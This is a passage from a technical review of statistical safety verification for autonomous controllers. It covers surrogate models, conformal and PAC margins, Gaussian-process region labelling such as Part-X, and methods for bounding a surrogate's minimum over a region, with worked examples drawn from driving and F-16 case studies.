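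The surrogate is a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Because it is small and piecewise linear, verification tools can check whether its prediction minus d stays positive over an entire region. Li and colleagues start with 1,000 runs and train the network in up to six rounds. If a round does not prove the region safe, they add 110 runs: 80 at random, 20 near the points where the surrogate's error was largest, and 10 where an attack algorithm finds the surrogate's highest and lowest predictions.

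The 30 targeted runs are not random draws, so the pseudocode includes a step that draws a separate sample for the error margin. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) presents an earlier version of the algorithm that adds extreme points in the same way, but its pseudocode has no such step.

The margin is the largest error in the separate sample. For the sample size, Li and colleagues use a result by Campi, Garatti and Prandini from 2009:

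n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 1)

With their settings of ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, this gives 1,582 runs, more than twice the 688 that the direct argument requires. Another version of the result covers finding the surrogate and its margin together from a single sample, and it adds the number of fitted coefficients inside the second bracket. A network of this size with 12 inputs has 3,251 coefficients, so this version would require about 650,000 runs. This is why Li and colleagues fit the network first and measure its error afterwards.

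If six rounds are not enough, the algorithm halves the region along the parameter that most influences the surrogate's predictions. It can do this at most twice in succession, so it examines up to seven regions. With six rounds each, that makes up to 42 margins, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being too small. The chance that at least one is too small can reach 4.2 percent, so confidence in the whole map is about 96 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for a single margin.

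A region is "PAC-model safe" if the surrogate's prediction minus d is high enough everywhere in it. If this check fails but no sampled run violated the requirement, the region is "PAC safe". Otherwise it is unsafe. Li and colleagues describe PAC safety as much weaker because it relies only on the samples. Yet both labels support the claim that, with 99.9 percent confidence, at least 99 percent of starts are safe. The PAC-model safe label is also supported by a fitted model that predicts enough distance throughout the region.

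The whole parameter space was PAC-model safe in two of the nine cases, one with a braking car and one with a pedestrian walking ahead. In the second version of each of these scenarios, only part of the space was PAC-model safe, and the case as a whole was PAC safe. One pedestrian crossing was also PAC safe. Failing runs showed that the other four cases were unsafe. In one of these, the other pedestrian crossing, the first split put 591 failing runs in one half and 144 in the other.

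Li and colleagues checked the safe labels with a genetic algorithm, which spent up to 14 days searching for failures in the braking and pedestrian-following cases. They report that it found none in the two fully PAC-model safe cases. In the pedestrian-following case that was only partly PAC-model safe, it found six failures in 3,150 runs, all outside the PAC-model safe part. This is some evidence that the stronger label means more in practice, but it rests on only six failures in a single case. They also conclude that the true failure rate in that case is below 6 in 3,150, because the search favours failures. That is plausible, but such a search can also concentrate on the wrong part of the space.

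In the partly safe braking case, the margin d was 8.21 metres, so the surrogate would have had to predict at least 8.41 metres everywhere to prove a gap of 0.2. Splitting the region by the height of the sun reduced d to 1.32 metres in one half. Li and colleagues suspected that such large errors were a sign of erratic driving, so they looked at Interfuser's internal outputs and found that it was stopping in the middle of the road for distant red lights and, in another case, for a red light that did not exist. It also braked repeatedly for the same stop line. A search for collisions would probably miss these faults, since a car that stops too often keeps its distance.

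Simulating the samples took 390 hours per case on average, 99.98 percent of the total time. At 2.34 minutes per random run, one sample of 1,582 runs takes about 62 hours, and the 688 runs needed for the direct argument would take about 27 hours. A conformal margin with α = 0.01 needs at least 99 calibration runs, which take just under four hours, but it does not come with a separate statement of confidence.

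## Labelling regions with Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a regression model that returns a standard deviation with every prediction. Unlike the conformal method, it needs no held-out runs, and its intervals are narrow near earlier runs and wide far from them. The runs also don't have to be random draws, so a method can choose parameter values where the controller seems likely to fail. However, the intervals are only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how ρ varies.

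### A prediction from two runs

A Gaussian process treats ρ as a random function. Before any run, the values of ρ at any finite list of points have a joint normal distribution. A covariance function, or kernel, sets how closely the values at two points are related. A common choice is

k(θ, θ′) = τ² exp(−|θ − θ′|² / ℓ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of ρ before any run, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. These settings are the model's hyperparameters. After m runs, ρ at a new θ still has a normal distribution. If the mean before any run is zero, the new mean and variance are

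μ̂(θ) = k(θ)ᵀ K⁻¹ r

s²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − k(θ)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(θ)

Here r is the list of the m robustness values, k(θ) is the list of covariances between θ and the m runs, and K is the m × m table of covariances among the runs. The prediction is a weighted sum of the observed values. The variance is τ², its value before any runs, minus the reduction due to the runs. Because the simulator is deterministic, s is zero at every θ where it has already run.

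Suppose the true robustness is 0.8 − θ, and runs at θ = 0 and θ = 1 give 0.8 and −0.2. With τ = 1 and ℓ = 1, the covariance is e⁻¹ = 0.368 between the two runs and 0.779 between either run and the midpoint θ = 0.5. Each run gets weight 0.779 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.569, so the prediction at the midpoint is 0.569 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.34. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.779 × 0.569 = 0.113, so the standard deviation s is also 0.34. The probability that ρ is positive at the midpoint is Φ(μ̂/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

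Other length scales give very different answers from the same two runs:

| Length scale ℓ | μ̂(0.5) | s(0.5) | 95 percent interval | Probability that ρ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.86 | [−1.46, 1.90] | 60% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | [−0.32, 1.00] | 84.5% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.09 | [0.14, 0.49] | over 99.9% |

With ℓ = 2, two runs are enough to label the midpoint safe. Quindlen (2018), in *Data-Driven Methods for Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, points out that many convergence guarantees assume the true hyperparameters are known, which is generally not the case in practice. Engineers usually estimate them by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. The model then treats these estimates as exact, so s does not include any uncertainty about them.

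The formula for s² contains no robustness values. With the same hyperparameters, s at the midpoint would still be 0.34 if the run at θ = 1 had given −20 instead of −0.2. But if the model is right, its intervals are valid however the runs were chosen, provided each choice used only earlier results. A conformal margin does not have this property.

### Positive, negative and undefined regions

Luca Bortolussi, Guido Sanguinetti and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes over the parameter space of stochastic models, mainly of chemical and genetic systems, in which two runs with the same θ can differ. In *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013) modelled average robustness as a function of θ and searched for the θ that maximised it. Their search rule picks the point with the highest upper confidence bound, a weighted sum of the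 prediction and its uncertainty, so it samples both promising and unexplored regions. When they let one reaction rate in a system of four reactions vary from 50 to 1,000, the search settled near 998 after about 34 evaluations of 100 runs each. In *Learning and Designing Stochastic Processes from Logical Constraints*, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2015) used the same rule to recover a model's parameters from records of which requirements its runs had satisfied. Both searches return a single parameter value rather than a map of parameter space.

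*Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2014) estimates, as a function of θ, the probability that a random run satisfies the requirement. Separate estimates at a set of parameter values give no rigorous estimate at nearby values, as *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (2021) notes. But under mild conditions the satisfaction probability is a differentiable function of θ, so runs at one value help estimate the probability at nearby values. Each run only passes or fails, so the Gaussian process models a hidden function, and Φ converts its values into probabilities.

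Randomness helps here because averaging over many possible runs smooths the function. The robustness of a deterministic controller is not averaged this way, so it keeps its kinks and jumps.

In *Bayesian Statistical Parameter Synthesis for Linear Temporal Properties of Stochastic Models*, Bortolussi and Silvetti (2018) used the fitted function to divide Θ into three classes. The user sets a threshold for the satisfaction probability, a confidence level, and the largest share of Θ that may stay undefined. A value θ is positive if the lower confidence bound at θ is above the threshold, negative if the upper bound is below it, and otherwise undefined. While the undefined class is too large, the algorithm simulates at more points inside it and refits the model.

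Their test case was an epidemic among 100 people, five of them infected at the start. The infection had to die out between 100 and 120 time units, and the threshold was a probability of 0.1. When both the infection rate and the recovery rate could vary, the algorithm started from 400 grid points with 1,000 runs each. It finished in 116 seconds, 7 percent of the time reported for an exact method. These runs were very fast. At the 2.34 minutes per run that Li and colleagues needed for their driving system, 400,000 runs would take almost two years.

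The confidence bounds apply to single points, so Bortolussi and Silvetti also needed a rule for the space between them. They divide Θ into small cells and check the corners of each. One rule is to multiply the steepest slope L of the satisfaction function by half the cell's diagonal and subtract the result from the lowest corner value. Another uses a separate L for each part of Θ. A quicker heuristic is to use cells much smaller than the length scale and raise the multiplier of s from 1.96 to 3.

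All three rules gave the same map in a test with one free parameter, where L was 4.31 and the cells were 0.0007 wide. Bortolussi and Silvetti checked the labels with 10,000 simulations at each of 300 points near the undefined class, and all were correct. However, L is the slope of the fitted function, so the rule that uses L does not protect against a narrow dip in the true function that the fit has missed.

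In *Bayesian Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks*, Molyneux, Wijesuriya and Abate (2020) used a three-way map for a further purpose, to calculate the probability that a real reaction network meets the requirement. They inferred a probability distribution for the network's unknown parameters from noisy measurements, then added up the probability inside the satisfying regions. Their map came from an exact tool, but the calculation would also work with a map from a Gaussian process.

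### Aiming runs at the boundary

Quindlen applied Gaussian processes to deterministic controllers scored by STL robustness, the setting of Fan and colleagues' loop. This MIT thesis predicts that a run passes if μ̂ is positive and takes the confidence in that prediction from p = Φ(μ̂/s). To choose the next run, Quindlen uses the entropy of the prediction:

E = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 when passing and failing are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. It is 0.62 at the midpoint of the two-run example with ℓ = 1. Choosing runs by s alone would spread them over all of Θ, including places where ρ is clearly far from zero, while choosing them by μ̂ alone would ignore the prediction's uncertainty.

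Ideally, the next run would be the one that most reduces the total entropy over all candidate points, but finding it requires a new fit for every candidate, and there can be millions. Considering only the drop in entropy at the candidate itself takes much less computation. A noise-free run brings the entropy there to zero, so the drop equals the current entropy.

The thesis also includes a version with a support vector machine, a classifier that learns only from whether each run passed or failed. On an adaptive controller with four uncertain parameters, choosing runs near the predicted boundary left less than half as many misclassified points after 750 runs as choosing them randomly or spreading them evenly. In two smaller examples, cross-validation (fitting on part of the runs and testing on the rest) overestimated the error when runs were chosen near the boundary, because they clustered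 where mistakes are most common. A separate random sample gave accurate error estimates but required extra runs.

When a system has several requirements, Quindlen fits a separate Gaussian process to each, because a single robustness value cannot be in both feet and degrees. The same approach would help with the gearbox requirement, where ρ switches between engine speed and car speed. A separate model could predict each margin, and the larger prediction would be the estimate of ρ.

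Labelling regions is a form of level set estimation, which means finding where an unknown function lies above or below a given value, here zero robustness. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier algorithms for this. One, by Shekhar and Javidi, fits a single Gaussian process to the whole space. Whether it splits a region depends on the estimated distance to the level set and the variance at the region's centre. A single process has the same length scale everywhere, so it is poorly suited to a function that is flat in one place and steep in another. Treed Gaussian processes avoid this by fitting a separate model in each part of the space, but they are designed for accurate prediction overall, not for finding a level set.

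### How Part-X works

Part-X combines separate models with a search for the boundary at zero. It repeats the following steps until the budget runs out, every region has a label, or the remaining regions are too small to split:

1. Split each unlabelled region into equal parts, usually two.
2. Count the runs that each part has inherited from its parent, and add evenly spread runs up to a minimum number.
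3. Add a fixed number of runs, each at the point with the highest expected improvement.
4. Fit a Gaussian process to the runs in the region, and estimate the lowest value of μ̂ − 1.96s and the highest value of μ̂ + 1.96s.
5. Label the region safe if the lowest value is above zero and unsafe if the highest is below zero. Otherwise leave it unlabelled.
6. Share out a further batch of runs among the regions that already have labels, refit their models, and withdraw any label whose interval now includes zero.

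The models differ slightly from the one in the two-run example. Each has a constant mean instead of a zero mean. This constant is estimated from the model's runs, and the formula for s² has an extra term for the uncertainty in that estimate. Each dimension also has its own length scale.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a run at θ would fall below the lowest robustness found in the region so far, ρ_min, counting runs that do not fall below it as zero:

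EI(θ) = (ρ_min − μ̂) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (ρ_min − μ̂)/s

Here φ is the standard normal density. In the two-run example with ℓ = 1, ρ_min is −0.2. Expected improvement is 0.008 at the midpoint and peaks at about 0.021 between θ = 0.75 and θ = 0.8, close to the true boundary at 0.8. But the rule is designed to find the minimum robustness rather than the boundary, so once a region contains a point with strongly negative robustness, it favours points where robustness might be lower still. In Pedrielli and colleagues' plots, the runs still concentrated along the boundary, probably because regions that cross it stay unlabelled and keep receiving runs.

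Step 4 uses random points instead of an optimiser. In the aircraft experiments, the algorithm drew 500 points in the region, took the lowest value of the lower bound μ̂ − 1.96s, repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. The lowest value at 500 random points is never below the true minimum and is usually above it, so the error makes the algorithm more likely to label a region safe. In a three-dimensional box where the lower bound rises at the same rate along each side, the average would lie about 7 percent of the way from the lowest value to the highest. The algorithm subtracts an allowance for the variation between the 20 rounds, but that does not remove the bias. Taking the lowest value from all 10,000 points would reduce the bias with no extra computation.

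Part-X can withdraw labels, which is an advantage over the conformal loop, which never returns to a labelled region. Part-X allocates further runs in proportion to the average probability of failure that each model predicts for its region. A region mislabelled as safe therefore gets more runs if its model predicts some chance of failure, but almost none if the model wrongly puts that chance near zero.

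The final output is an estimate of the failing volume, found either by adding up the volumes of the unsafe and unlabelled boxes or by measuring the part of Θ where a chosen quantile of the Gaussian process is below zero. Dividing this estimate by the volume of Θ gives the estimated share of uniformly random starts that fail. Pedrielli and colleagues interpret the result as the probability that a failing input exists, but for a deterministic system a failing input either exists or does not.

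The Part-X paper criticizes the conformal method of Fan and colleagues for giving no point estimates, although the method's surrogate predicts ρ at every θ. It also objects that the user must supply a sampling distribution. Part-X doesn't ask for one because it measures regions by volume, which amounts to assuming a uniform distribution.

### Benchmarks and an F-16

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on three standard functions from the optimisation literature, each shifted down so that it is negative over part of its domain. They repeated each run 50 times, with a budget of 5,000 evaluations per run.

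| Function | Area of the domain | Negative area, random sampling | Negative area, Gaussian processes | Unsafe and unlabelled boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 1.626 | 1.628 | 1.901 |
| Goldstein–Price | 4 | 0.302 | 0.304 | 1.176 |
| Himmelblau | 100 | 17.030 | 17.671 | 31.953 |

The Gaussian-process estimates agree well with random sampling, though the estimate for Himmelblau's function is 4 percent higher. Adding up the boxes gives much larger areas, almost four times too large for Goldstein–Price, because many boxes along the boundary were still unlabelled when the budget ran out. These functions are smooth polynomials, so they suit a Gaussian process far better than a controller's robustness, which can have kinks and jumps.

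The other test used a simplified F-16 with an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. This controller is conventional, not learned. The parameters are the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles, and the altitude must stay above zero for 15 seconds. Part-X again had 50 repeats of 5,000 simulations each, as did uniform random sampling. The volumes below are in millionths.

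| Starting altitude (feet) | Repeats with a failing run: Part-X | Repeats with a failing run: random | Failing volume: Part-X | Failing volume: random | Lowest ρ found by Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 | 679 | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.89 | 2.33 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 4.17 | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.34 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
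| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 |

Part-X is better than random sampling at finding rare failures. At 2,338.4 feet, it found a failure in four repeats, while 250,000 random runs found none.

The published volumes appear to be in cubic radians rather than shares of Θ. At 2,338 feet, 15 of the 50 random batches contained a failure, so at least 15 of the 250,000 random starts failed, or 60 in a million. If the volumes were shares, the published figure for random sampling would be 2.33 in a million, which is below that minimum. The three angle ranges multiply to a volume of about 0.0129 cubic radians, and dividing the published failing volume at 2,300 feet by this gives a failing share of 5.3 percent.

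On this reading, Part-X overestimates the failing share when failures are very rare or absent. At 2,338.5 feet its estimate corresponds to 0.024 percent of starts, so 250,000 random starts should have included about 59 failures, but they included none. The lowest robustness Part-X found was 0.06, so the aircraft cleared the ground by less than an inch. The fitted models evidently dip below zero where the true robustness does not. This error is on the cautious side, but s did not indicate it, since the estimates based on the 50, 95 and 99 percent quantiles are identical to the last published digit.

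Pedrielli and colleagues call the result at 2,350 feet inconclusive because the interval for the failing volume includes zero, and they leave the decision to the engineer. They call the result at 2,338 feet conclusive, although that interval also starts at zero. The result at 2,338 feet is conclusive because Part-X found failing runs there.

### What the guarantee rests on

The 2021 preprint derives probabilistic bounds on the volume that Part-X mislabels. The proofs assume that ρ is bounded, that Θ divides into subregions on which ρ is smooth, that the first runs in a region produce a model that passes cross-validation, and that the hyperparameters of the Gaussian processes are known. Part-X estimates the overall mean and variance from the runs, so the experiments do not meet the last condition. The smoothness assumption allows kinks and jumps between subregions, but Part-X halves boxes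 without regard to where the jumps are, so some of its boxes will contain one.

For each region, the proofs use an error term adapted from a theorem that David McAllester published in 1999:

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln m + 1) / m

Here m is the number of runs in the region, α is the permitted probability that the bound fails, and p is a probability from the Gaussian process, used in the proofs. With p = 0.5, α = 0.05 and m = 100, the term is 0.139. According to the theorem, at most 13.9 percent of the region then disagrees with its label, with 95 percent confidence. If 100 independent random runs all pass, the direct argument behind the 59-run rule gives a limit of 3 percent at the same confidence.

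Pedrielli and colleagues then take 1 − 0.139 = 0.861 as the probability that the wrongly labelled volume in the region is within tolerance, although the theorem bounds a share of the region, not this probability. They multiply the values for all regions, treating the regions as independent.

The product is about 0.22 for ten regions and below 0.001 for fifty, which would use the whole budget of 5,000 runs. Reaching 0.95 with ten regions would take about 4,200 runs per region. In the F-16 experiments, a new region could be labelled after 40 runs, when the term is 0.30. So even if the proofs were sound, the guarantee would be very weak at the budgets that Pedrielli and colleagues used.

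The choice of p is also a problem. McAllester's theorem appears to require a prior probability that the user fixes before seeing any data, but the proofs compute p from the fitted model, as the probability that ρ is zero or negative given the runs. For a region labelled safe, p therefore shrinks as the estimated probability of safety rises, which weakens the bound. With p = 0.001 instead of 0.5, the term rises from 0.139 to 0.201. Theorems of this kind also assume independent random runs, whereas expected improvement uses the results of earlier runs to choose each new one.

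Most of the bounds hold only if the wrongly labelled volume is already within the tolerance, which is nearly what they are meant to establish. The proofs later derive a lower limit on the probability that this condition holds, but they use bounds that already assume it, so the argument is circular as it stands.

The label in step 5 has a separate weakness that would remain even if the proofs were repaired. If the model is right, ρ lies above μ̂ − 1.96s with probability 97.5 percent at any one θ. Labelling the whole region safe requires this bound to hold at every θ in it at once. In a region much wider than the length scale, distant points are almost independent, so the probability that the bound holds at all of them is about 0.78 for ten such points and 0.28 for fifty.

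Pointwise bounds support a weaker claim. If the lower bound is above zero everywhere in a region, each θ fails with probability at most 2.5 percent, so the expected failing share of the region is also at most 2.5 percent. This allows for a few failing starts, as a conformal label does, but unlike that label it depends on the Gaussian process being a correct model of ρ.

### Bounds that hold everywhere at once

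To give a guarantee for every θ in a region, a method would have to replace 1.96 with a multiplier large enough to cover all points at once. One way is to lay a grid over the region and divide the permitted error probability among its points. The multiplier then rises to about 3.5 for 101 points on a line, and to about 5.5 for a three-dimensional box with 101 points along each side, about a million in all. The intervals become less than three times as wide, so this part is manageable.

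The space between the grid points is harder to cover because doing so requires an upper limit on the slope of ρ itself. Bortolussi and Silvetti took the slope from their fitted function, which is reasonable for a smooth satisfaction probability estimated from many runs. For a black-box controller, nobody knows the slope in advance, and where ρ jumps, the slope has no upper limit.

Another way to bound the error uses neither a grid nor probability. For a deterministic simulator and a kernel with τ = 1, the error |ρ(θ) − μ̂(θ)| is at most B × s(θ) at every θ, where B is a measure of the size and roughness of ρ that depends on the kernel. However, B is hard to find. In the two-run example with ℓ = 1, every function that passes through both results has a B of at least 0.96, but the results give no upper limit because the function could vary by any amount between the two runs.

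For the kernel used here, B is finite only for extremely smooth functions. The example ρ = |v| − 0.05 has no finite B because it has a kink. A rougher kernel can give a finite B for some functions with kinks, but it widens the intervals. No continuous kernel gives a finite B for a function with a jump. A Gaussian process avoids these requirements only when the guarantee comes from another method, for instance when the process is the surrogate in the conformal loop or only guides a sound verifier.

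## Choosing the regression model and bounding it over a region

The loop works with any regression model, and the conformal margin is valid whichever one is used. But the choice of model affects how many regions get a label and how many simulations that takes. The model's errors determine d, its predictions over the region determine the spread v_max − v_min, and its form determines how hard it is to find v_min and v_max.

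### Errors and spread

A region's interval has width v_max − v_min + 2d, so smaller errors do not always give a narrower interval. The table compares four surrogates for the earlier sharp-valley example, ρ = |v| − 0.05 for velocities between −0.5 and 0.5. Starts are uniformly distributed, α = 0.05, and the calibration set is large. One surrogate is a regression tree, which divides the region into boxes called leaves and predicts a constant in each.

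| Surrogate | v_min | v_max | d | Interval for ρ | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | [−0.04, 0.44] | 0.48 |
| Tree with four equal leaves | 0.075 | 0.325 | 0.119 | [−0.04, 0.44] | 0.49 |
| Quadratic | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.07 | [−0.03, 0.58] | 0.61 |
| Exact copy of ρ | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | [−0.05, 0.45] | 0.50 |

The best straight line is flat because the valley is symmetric. Its margin is more than three times the quadratic's, but its interval is narrower because its predictions are constant. Any valid interval has to contain about 95 percent of the region's robustness values, so even a perfect surrogate cannot make the interval much narrower than the range of those values. All four intervals contain zero, so the loop rightly splits the region whichever surrogate it uses.

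A better model helps when ρ varies unevenly. Suppose ρ = 0.1 + 2θ² for θ between 0 and 1, so every start passes. A quadratic fits this exactly, and the loop labels the region safe without splitting it. A straight-line fit has v_min = −0.23 and d = 0.28, so its lower bound is −0.52. The loop then has to split the region and then its left half, so it processes five regions instead of one and runs 500 simulations instead of 100.

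### Kinks, jumps, few runs and outliers

Fan and colleagues tried polynomials of degree 2, simple neural networks and Gaussian processes. They did not try trees, which have different strengths.

| Model | Kinks | Jumps | Few runs | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-2 polynomial | rounds them off | large errors on both sides | works with few parameters | can shift the whole fit |
| Small ReLU network | can reproduce them | steep ramp | often fits poorly | can distort a wide area |
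| Gaussian process, smooth kernel | rounds them off locally | overshoots nearby | works, but depends on the length scale | distorts the area around them |
| Regression tree | staircase | exact if parallel to an axis | very coarse | usually changes one leaf |

A jump in ρ can leave part of a region unknown even when every start passes. Suppose ρ is 0.2 for θ below 0.3 and 2.2 above it. A straight line fitted to ρ has v_min = 0.34 and d = 0.98, so its lower bound is −0.64 and the loop splits the region. Splitting doesn't help, because the jump has the same height in every smaller box that contains it, and the loop would normally end with a minimum-size box that stays unknown. A tree can place a leaf boundary between the two runs on either side of the jump. With 50 fitting runs, the gap between neighbouring runs holds about 2 percent of the starts, so the tree has large errors on fewer than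 the permitted 5 percent. Its margin is then close to zero, and the loop marks the region safe on the first attempt. With several parameters, a jump can follow a slanted or curved boundary, which a tree needs many leaves to approximate.

The number of runs limits how flexible a model can be. A degree-2 polynomial in k parameters has (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 coefficients, which is 6 for two parameters and 55 for nine. With 100 runs per region, half of them for calibration, the remaining 50 are too few to fit the nine-parameter model by ordinary least squares. The artificial-pancreas experiments use 10 runs per region, which leaves five for fitting, too few even for two parameters.

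Outliers arise easily when robustness switches units, as in the gearbox requirement. If 49 fitting runs have speed margins near 5 and one has an engine-speed margin of 200, the mean of all 50 is about 9, so a constant fitted by least squares is off by about 4 for nearly every start. The median is still near 5. A single extreme run in the calibration set does less damage, unless the set is so small that d is its largest error.

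### Why an ordinary optimiser gives the wrong bound

The argument for labelling a region safe requires v_min to be no higher than the lowest prediction anywhere in the region, a condition that Qin and colleagues state. But an optimiser returns the lowest prediction among the points it has visited, which may be higher than the true minimum.

For example, suppose the surrogate has two valleys, with lowest predictions of 0.12 and 0.03, and d is 0.05. A local optimiser that starts near the shallower valley returns 0.12, and the loop labels the region safe with a lower bound of 0.07. The correct lower bound is −0.02, so the loop should have split the region.

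Random search errs in the same direction, but its error is easy to control. It draws N values of θ from the distribution over the region and takes the lowest prediction among them. A new start is equally likely to have any rank among all N + 1 predictions, so the probability that its prediction is lower than all the others is at most 1/(N + 1). The probability behind the safe label is therefore at least 1 − α − 1/(N + 1), instead of 1 − α. With α = 0.05 and N = 10,000, that is 94.99 percent instead of 95. Evaluating a surrogate 10,000 times usually takes well under a second.

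Random search is therefore good enough for a statistical label if the points come from the right distribution. A local optimiser offers no such bound, since it may keep stopping at the same local minimum however long it runs. A valid v_min is essential when the claim must hold for every θ, for instance when the surrogate's error is known to be at most d throughout the region.

### Valid bounds for each model

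For a linear surrogate, b + w₁θ₁ + … + w_kθ_k, the lowest prediction over a box is always at a corner. Each parameter takes its lower limit if its weight is positive and its upper limit if its weight is negative, so finding the corner takes k comparisons and no optimiser. For a regression tree, v_min is simply the smallest value among the leaves that overlap the region. If the surrogate is a sum of many trees, adding up each tree's smallest value over the region gives a valid lower bound, but usually one that is too low, because the trees may reach their minima in different places.

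The crudest way to bound a polynomial is interval arithmetic, which bounds each term separately. For example, μ̂(θ) = 0.3 − θ + θ² has a true minimum of 0.05 on [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic uses −θ ≥ −1 and θ² ≥ 0 to get a lower bound of −0.7, which is loose because no single θ makes both terms that small.

Bernstein bounds are tighter. On [0, 1], a quadratic a₀ + a₁θ + a₂θ² is a weighted average of its Bernstein coefficients, a₀, a₀ + a₁/2 and a₀ + a₁ + a₂. The weights, (1 − θ)², 2θ(1 − θ) and θ², are never negative and add up to 1, so the polynomial cannot fall below the smallest Bernstein coefficient. In the example, these coefficients are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, so the bound is −0.2. Halving the interval once raises the bound to exactly 0.05 on both halves.

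A quadratic with few parameters does not need these bounds. Its minimum over a two-dimensional box is at a corner, at a turning point along an edge, or at a turning point in the interior, so there are at most nine candidates to check. The number of candidates triples with each additional parameter and exceeds half a million for twelve parameters.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the minimum of a small one can be found exactly by checking the ends of its linear pieces. For example, the network 0.1 + ReLU(θ) − 2 ReLU(θ − 0.5) on [0, 1] equals 0.1 + θ up to θ = 0.5 and 1.1 − θ after that, so its minimum is 0.1. Interval arithmetic gives a much looser lower bound of −0.9. A large network has far too many pieces to list, so verification tools combine splitting with conservative approximations. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution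 Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh applied one such tool, NNV, to a network with three hidden layers of 20, 50 and 90 neurons. They divided a two-dimensional set of initial states into 400 pieces to tighten the result, and NNV took 22.5 seconds to process all of them.

### Branch and bound for Gaussian processes

The mean of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each run used in the fit. With the usual kernels, each value falls as θ moves away from that run, so over a box it is highest at the point nearest the run and lowest at the farthest corner. Using the lowest value for each run with a positive weight and the highest value for each run with a negative weight gives a lower bound on the mean over the box.

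This bound can be loose, but splitting the box improves it. Suppose runs at θ = 0 and θ = 1 give 0.8 and 0.6, with τ = ℓ = 1. The mean is then

μ̂(θ) = 0.67 exp(−θ²) + 0.35 exp(−(θ − 1)²)

and its true minimum on [0, 1] is 0.60, at θ = 1. The bound on the whole interval is only 0.38. After one halving, it is 0.65 on the left and 0.52 on the right. The prediction at θ = 1 is already known to be 0.60, so the minimum cannot be in the left half, and the search can drop it. Halving the right half gives 0.66 and 0.58, which rules out another quarter. This is branch and bound: split, bound each piece and discard the pieces that cannot contain the minimum.

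The labelling loop could stop even earlier because it only checks whether v_min exceeds d. If d were 0.5, the bound of 0.52 after the first halving would be enough for a safe label.

*An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization* (Tang, Kudva and colleagues, 2026) speeds up this kind of search with an algorithm called PALM-Mean. It uses the simple nearest-and-farthest bound only for runs with little influence on the current box. For the others, it encloses the kernel between piecewise linear functions of the distance, which takes more computation but gives a tighter bound. One test minimises a function that combines two Gaussian-process means, fitted to 78 chemical experiments with four input variables.

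| Solver | Time in seconds | Lowest value found | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALM-Mean, one core | 33.5 | −1.43 | −1.53 |
| SCIP | 106.9 | −1.43 | −1.53 |
| MAiNGO | 600 (time limit) | −1.43 | −4.95 |
| BARON | 600 (time limit) | −1.43 | −23.24 |

All four solvers found the same lowest value, but only the values in the right-hand column could serve as v_min. PALM-Mean and SCIP stopped when the gap fell to 0.1, the tolerance Tang and colleagues set. For the mountain car, whose robustness is measured in units of position, a gap of 0.1 could easily prevent a safe label, so an engineer would want a smaller one.

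On a two-dimensional test function with many valleys, PALM-Mean solved every instance with up to 1,500 data points within 600 seconds on one core. A region with two parameters and 50 fitting runs is a far smaller problem. Problems with more parameters are harder. In six dimensions, PALM-Mean used 16 cores and solved nearly all instances with up to 500 points within the same time limit.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) bounds both the mean and the variance of a Gaussian process over a region. The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops, and come within any chosen distance of the true extremes after finitely many steps. Subtracting 1.96 times the highest possible standard deviation from the lowest possible mean would give Part-X a valid version of the lower bound it now estimates from random points.

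### The cost of finding v_min and v_max

The loop must recompute v_min and v_max for every region it examines. For a degree-2 polynomial in the mountain car's two parameters, checking the nine candidate points takes almost no time and gives both values exactly. A neural network, or a Gaussian process with a common kernel, requires a search each time.

With a fast simulator, such a search could take longer than the simulation runs. In the driving experiments of Li and colleagues, each run took more than two minutes, so simulation would take up almost all the time.

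Qin and colleagues reported in 2024 that fitting a Gaussian process to 100 runs took 0.035 seconds on average and that simulation dominated the runtime. They did not report a separate time for optimisation.

### Were Gaussian processes really better?

Qin and colleagues report that they tried different regression models on every case study and that Gaussian processes had the smallest errors, and so the narrowest intervals. However, they include no table comparing the models, so it's unclear how large the difference was or whether it was the same in every case.

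The kernel they describe makes the claim surprising. It is the sum of a dot-product kernel, σ₀² + θ·θ′, and a white-noise kernel, which is 1 if θ and θ′ are the same and 0 otherwise. At a new θ the white-noise part is zero, so the prediction is

μ̂(θ) = Σ aᵢ (σ₀² + θ·θᵢ) = σ₀² Σ aᵢ + θ·(Σ aᵢθᵢ)

where the sums run over the fitting runs θᵢ and the weights aᵢ come from their robustness values. Neither Σ aᵢ nor Σ aᵢθᵢ depends on θ, so the prediction is linear in θ. With two parameters, the surrogate is a plane.

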